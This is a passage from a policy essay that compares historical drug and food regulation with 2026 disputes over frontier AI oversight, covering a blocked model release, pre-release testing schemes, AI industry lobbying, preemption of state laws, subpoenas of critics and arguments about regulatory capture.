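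Other developers could learn from this that a model might be blocked, but little about what would get it blocked. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that month only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary scheme. A scheme with that threat behind it is hardly voluntary, yet developers have none of the protections that a drug maker had under the 1938 Act. Kelsey told Merrell what its application lacked, and Merrell could have demanded a hearing if the FDA had refused the application.

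Secrecy also left the government open to suspicion. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it. This does not show that the letter was retaliation, but officials had no good way to prove it wasn't without publishing evidence. At first they had a sound reason to keep the technique secret, since criminals could have copied it, but that reason was much weaker once the new classifier blocked the technique.

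The legal power that Lutnick used is also badly suited to blocking a dangerous product. It covers foreigners' access to technology, so it stopped Fable completely only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked passports could keep selling a dangerous model to Americans. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office called the action a significant new use of export controls and asked what it meant for the rest of the industry.

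### Proposals for a lawful veto

Anthropic said in a statement on 12 June that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". At the end of the month it proposed part of such a process, a scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate each technique by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it.

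If such a scale had existed in early June, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could at least have argued over the same criteria. Anthropic would have given Amazon's technique a low score on the first question, and officials would have had to explain why they disagreed. But the proposal sets no score that would justify taking a model offline, and it is being drafted by the companies it would apply to.

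Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help the testers, and computing power. These promises covered only Anthropic, which could withdraw them. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law for all frontier developers. The law would require them to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company, and it would let the government block risky training. Amodei's critics called the plan an attempt to capture the regulator, but it would bind Anthropic too.

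| Arrangement | Tests before release | Power to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 drug law | Required, for safety | FDA, if it acted in time |
| 1962 drug law | Required, for safety and effectiveness | FDA, whose approval every new drug needs |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release | None in the order, though officials have used export controls |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | None |
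| EU AI Act | Required of the most capable models, by the developer | European Commission, which can restrict or recall a model after release |
| Anthropic's June commitments | Promised by one company | None |
| Amodei's November plan | Required, with outside testers | Government, for risky training |

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised its testing framework in August but not published it, so the American scheme remained hard to judge in the autumn. The 30 days are also short for some kinds of review. A team can run a large set of automated cyberattack tests in that time, but METR and Anthropic spent about two months on their first review of sabotage risk, and METR still had to take several answers on trust.

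Amodei's plan deals better with what happens before release, because it would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A veto over sales alone would not restrict that use, just as the 1938 Act did not stop Merrell from handing out thalidomide tablets while Kelsey was still reviewing its application.

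## How industries push back against verifiers

Few industries have asked for a government veto over their own work, as Amodei did in November 2026. Medicine sellers mostly fought the people who wanted to check them by lobbying legislatures, suing critics, and ending sales in a state whose law they disliked. Whiskey distillers and drug companies did better by helping shape the rules. AI companies have used versions of all these methods, but they disagree about which rules they want, so they have spent some of their money fighting each other.

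### Lobbying

The Proprietary Association's by-laws listed innocent aims, such as protecting trade marks and promoting harmony among members, and left out legislation. Yet in 1904 the association spent $8,516.26, of which $6,606.95 went to its Legislative Committee. Mark Sullivan, whose article appears with Adams's series, complained that the treasurer reported this as a single sum without saying who had received it.

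The committee spent about $240,000 in today's money, less than one cent for every $100 of medicine that the trade sold at wholesale. The association could spend so little because newspapers that had signed the red clause did much of the lobbying. Sullivan, citing Frank Cheney, wrote that the association had once spent up to $75,000 a year on corrupting legislators. But in the speech Sullivan quoted, Cheney mentioned only a "$75,000 loss" that the contracts would prevent, and he may have meant the cost of ordinary lobbying.

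One member advised against buying votes because the association might pay the wrong man and lose anyway. V. Mott Pierce, who chaired the committee, proposed a permanent bureau instead. By late 1905 the association had a lawyer in Chicago, a permanent secretary, and an agent in every state who read each day's new bills. When a bill on patent medicines appeared, the agent telegraphed the text to headquarters. Headquarters sent copies to the members, who wired the newspapers that carried their advertisements. Pierce also suggested that a friendly legislator could introduce a labelling bill, have it sent to his own committee, and hold it there until the session ended.

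W. A. Talbot of Piso's Consumption Cure, the association's retiring president, told physicians that every reason for publishing his formulas applied equally to their prescriptions. He had a point, since many patients could not read a prescription, though the druggist who filled it or another physician could.

AI companies and their investors spend far more, much of it on elections. They give to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describe two rival networks.

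| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million |
| Stated aim | Light regulation, with one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

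Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The gift may still help campaigns indirectly, because covering a group's other costs can free other donors' money for them.

Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran for a seat in Congress in June 2026 and finished second. Leading the Future helped defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and did not oppose regulation.

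In November the network also lost the competitive race it had spent the most on. It had spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, whose victorious Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats over the election cycle, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

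A super PAC can hide such failures by giving money to candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed this for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that served as a model for the AI ones. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election, so its overall win rate would be a poor measure of its influence.

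The money may have had some effect despite the defeats. Democrats did well across the country, and some of the losing Republicans might have done worse without it. A state legislator who saw Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores might also decide not to regulate AI, and that effect would not show up in election results.

### Overriding state laws

The campaign for a single national rulebook has had little success in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency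 can erase a state law.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft AI bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the federal government would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

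This was a much more serious offer than the 2025 ban, which would have blocked state laws without replacing them. California's SB 53 does not require audits. But developers replace their models every few months, so three years is a long time to stop states from responding to new problems.

Food companies made a similar request around 1900. A director of a large Chicago wholesaler told the Senate that keeping up with the different food laws required "a lawyer for each State". Law and Libecap note that some companies also hoped a national law would override stricter state ones. A company could have both motives, and the complaint about differing laws was reasonable. States also had trouble enforcing their own laws, because sellers could avoid them by shipping goods from outside the state in unopened packages.

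Congress had not passed a national AI standard by early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expected state laws to keep differing, although they thought a federal standard was possible once Democrats took control of both chambers in January.

### Withdrawing from a market

According to Sullivan, health officials had pressed for labelling laws in about twenty states a year for twenty years before North Dakota passed one in 1905. The law required makers to disclose on the label any alcohol above 5 per cent and any of several drugs, including opium and cocaine.

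Accounts differ on how the sellers responded. Adams wrote that the Proprietary Association resolved that its members should not offer goods for sale in the state. The University of Toledo Libraries' *Patent Medicine* and Sullivan both report that members voted to remove their advertisements from all the state's newspapers.

Both accounts are probably right. Cheney explained in his letter to the Emporia *Gazette* that his company had withdrawn from North Dakota, so its contracts no longer obliged it to advertise there. A seller that left the state had no use for advertisements in it. (Adams and Sullivan also give different dates for the law, January 1906 and July 1905. It may have taken effect in July and given makers until January to change their labels.)

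Cheney said he left because he would not publish his formula. But according to Adams, the law required makers to disclose only certain ingredients. Cheney would have had to disclose the 14.75 per cent alcohol that Massachusetts chemists had found in Hall's Catarrh Cure.

Sullivan thought the sellers wanted to punish the newspapers, which might press for repeal after a year without the sellers' advertising. The boycott would cost the sellers little in North Dakota, where only about one American in 200 lived. The federal Act of 1906 soon made it pointless by requiring similar labels on medicines shipped between states, since the sellers could not boycott the whole country.

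AI developers have also held products back. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union. It blamed unpredictable regulation, but its main dispute was over privacy law and the use of Europeans' posts for training, not over anyone checking its safety claims. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Leaving a market of about 450 million people would have cost OpenAI far more than leaving North Dakota cost Cheney.

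A developer can also cut off the people who study it. In August 2021 Facebook, now Meta, disabled the accounts of New York University researchers investigating political advertisements on its site. It cited users' privacy and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but an FTC official replied that the settlement did not require Facebook to disable the accounts. Clear cases of a frontier developer ending an evaluator's access because of a harsh report are harder to find. This is only mildly reassuring, since any company could have left METR's four-company assessment without the public hearing about it.

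### Lawsuits and subpoenas

A verifier that named a bad product risked a libel suit. Cramp wrote that sellers had sued the AMA many times for a total of many millions of dollars, but that only two of the suits had come to trial in more than 25 years.

One lawsuit against the American Medical Association (AMA) concerned Wine of Cardui, an alcoholic tonic for women made by the Chattanooga Medicine Company in Tennessee. After a trial of about three months in Chicago in 1916, the jury found for the company but awarded it only one cent, and the company had to pay its own costs. In the other case, a jury in Davenport, Iowa, decided that the AMA was justified in calling Norman Baker, who sold a supposed cancer cure, a quack.

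The damages were only one cent, but lawyers for a three-month trial would have cost the AMA far more. Cramp did not say what it spent on its defence, so his account does not show that the suit was harmless. The AMA could draw on the income from its journal, but a small newspaper facing the same suit might have withdrawn its article. Sellers could therefore gain from threatening to sue without ever going to court.

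In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several non-profits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from changing its non-profit structure. One went to Encode, a three-person group that had worked on SB 53 and filed a brief supporting Musk. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

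Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas were a normal part of a lawsuit. He said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating the groups that opposed its restructuring. Encode said Musk did not fund it.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask who had paid for Encode's brief, but that doesn't explain why it also asked for documents about SB 53, which had nothing to do with Musk's claims. The Midas Project, which also received a subpoena, had not joined the lawsuit. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers refused to cover the group because of the dispute. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said that doing so was possibly a risk to his career.

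The subpoenas differed from the medicine makers' suits because OpenAI did not seek damages from the non-profits or claim that their criticisms were false. But finding a lawyer and searching years of messages can be a serious burden for a group of three people, even if the company never wins anything.

### Helping to write the rules

Distillers of straight whiskey, mainly in Kentucky, Maryland, Virginia and Pennsylvania, were losing customers to blends from Illinois, Indiana and Ohio. These distillers, who were allies of Harvey Wiley, wanted regulation because it would hurt the blenders. They supported pure-food bills that would have made blenders list their whiskey's contents on the label. The blenders objected that this would expose trade secrets, and their trade association helped defeat several bills.

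Law and Libecap found that senators from the straight-whiskey states were more likely to support reform, other things being equal. The coefficient was 2.23 in 1903 (standard error 0.62) and 1.94 in 1906 (standard error 0.71). This is firmer evidence than they had for the influence of medicine makers, although it depends on only eight senators.

Drinkers also gained from knowing what they were buying, so the distillers' motive does not show that the rule was bad. The distillers soon lost their advantage because Wiley's successors were mostly professional officials without close ties to the industry.

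Dairy farmers obtained a cruder form of protection. An 1886 law taxed margarine at two cents a pound and charged every maker $600 a year. The flat fee fell hardest on small firms. It came to six cents a pound for a firm making 10,000 pounds a year, but less than a tenth of a cent a pound for one making a million.

After the 1962 drug amendments, some members of Congress wanted to go further by shortening drug patents, requiring doctors to prescribe by generic name and putting the government in charge of testing new drugs. Tobbell argues in *Allied Against Reform* that drug companies blocked these plans by allying with the American Medical Association and academic physicians.

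The alliance grew out of older connections. Companies had long hired university researchers as consultants and paid for fellowships. In 1948 a Harvard administrator wrote to the president of Merck suggesting ways the company could support research at the university, and added that it could recruit graduating students. Companies and medical schools also both feared that more federal money would bring federal control of medicine.

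In 1959 the pharmacologist Louis Lasagna proposed that industry and universities advise the government together. The drug manufacturers' trade body liked the idea but did not act on it, because the FDA did not yet seem threatening enough. After Congress strengthened the agency, industry and its university allies established the Drug Research Board, which advised officials on drug policy.

Officials had good reason to listen, because the FDA could hardly do without outside scientists. In 1955 a citizens' committee had found that the agency needed three to four times its budget and a thousand more inspectors. The physicians, for their own part, wanted to keep choosing their patients' drugs without interference. Tobbell's evidence shows that the companies protected their prices and brand names but did not undo the 1962 law, and the FDA kept its veto.

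AI regulators could easily come to depend on developers in the same way, because few other people know how to test a frontier model. The staff Anthropic offered to the government's testers would be useful, but they would also bring the company's views about which tests matter.

### Would strict rules protect the leading developers?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made the charge of self-interest most directly. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Here the phrase means that large companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Sacks argued that big developers could absorb the fixed costs, but those building the many small custom models that businesses use could not.

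The burden of compliance depends on which companies the law covers. Suppose, for illustration, that audits and paperwork cost a developer $10 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 50 per cent for a company with $20 million. If the law applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as the strictest parts of SB 53 do, the cost would always be less than 2 per cent of revenue.

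Amodei proposed his law for frontier developers, so unless Congress drafts it badly, it should not reach a small firm that adapts a model for its own customers. A new company that wanted to train a frontier model would have to comply, but it would already need enormous sums for computing. Sacks's objection is therefore a better reason to set a high threshold than to reject the plan. However, a high threshold would exempt smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which worry some safety advocates.

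The developers give other reasons for wanting rules. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Amodei argued that AI was advancing much faster than legislation, and that frontier models should have to pass rigorous tests, as cars, aeroplanes and drugs do. In November he added that only a law could make every company comply. Altman and Brockman warned in a memo that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

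In September, David Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). They don't need permission, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals without making the world much safer. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. The delay shows that the company could manage a short pause, but not that it could manage a long one while others continued.

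A shared slowdown could still suit the leaders, because each is less likely to lose its position to another if they all slow down together. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace even if it meant less growth. But a mandatory wait before using a much stronger model would hurt the leading company most, because rivals with weaker models could use the time to catch up. The straight-whiskey distillers did not ask for anything that would have hurt them as much.

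Capture alone also doesn't explain Brockman's conduct well. He signed the memo in favour of shared limits, yet he is among the largest donors to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation. Someone who mainly wanted strict rules to keep out competitors would have little reason to fund a campaign against them. Brockman may instead want a few federal limits on the most powerful systems and few state laws about anything else.

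Self-interest may well influence the details, such as who drafts the tests and which companies are exempt. The developers' response when Congress considers a bill with specific costs will be better evidence of their sincerity. They have risked little so far. On 29 September they signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal.

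### The case against new AI rules

Opponents of new rules can make a good case without questioning anyone's motives. Their best argument is that there is no settled way to measure the worst dangers, so a law passed now might require the wrong tests, and developers would then work to pass them. Legislators can be slow to correct such mistakes, as when Congress left the Sherley Amendment's requirement to prove fraud in place for 26 years.

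Delay could also do harm. If AI speeds up medical research, some patients will suffer when a regulator holds back a useful model. An American rule might help foreign developers that did not have to follow it. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models, some of them Chinese, are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities. If only American developers had to wait 60 to 90 days, they could lose roughly a quarter to three-quarters of a lead that size.

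Opponents can also point to the order against Fable 5, which officials issued without publishing their evidence. A government with a permanent veto might use it against a company it disliked. A model is also usually the same in every state, so fifty separate sets of tests would waste effort that developers could spend finding real faults.

These are serious objections to a government veto, especially one with vague standards. They are much weaker against truthful disclosure or outside audits, which need not delay a release and could help researchers learn which tests work. The complaint about differing state laws supports having one good federal law, not having none. The difficulty of measuring danger also prevents a developer from showing that its model is safe.
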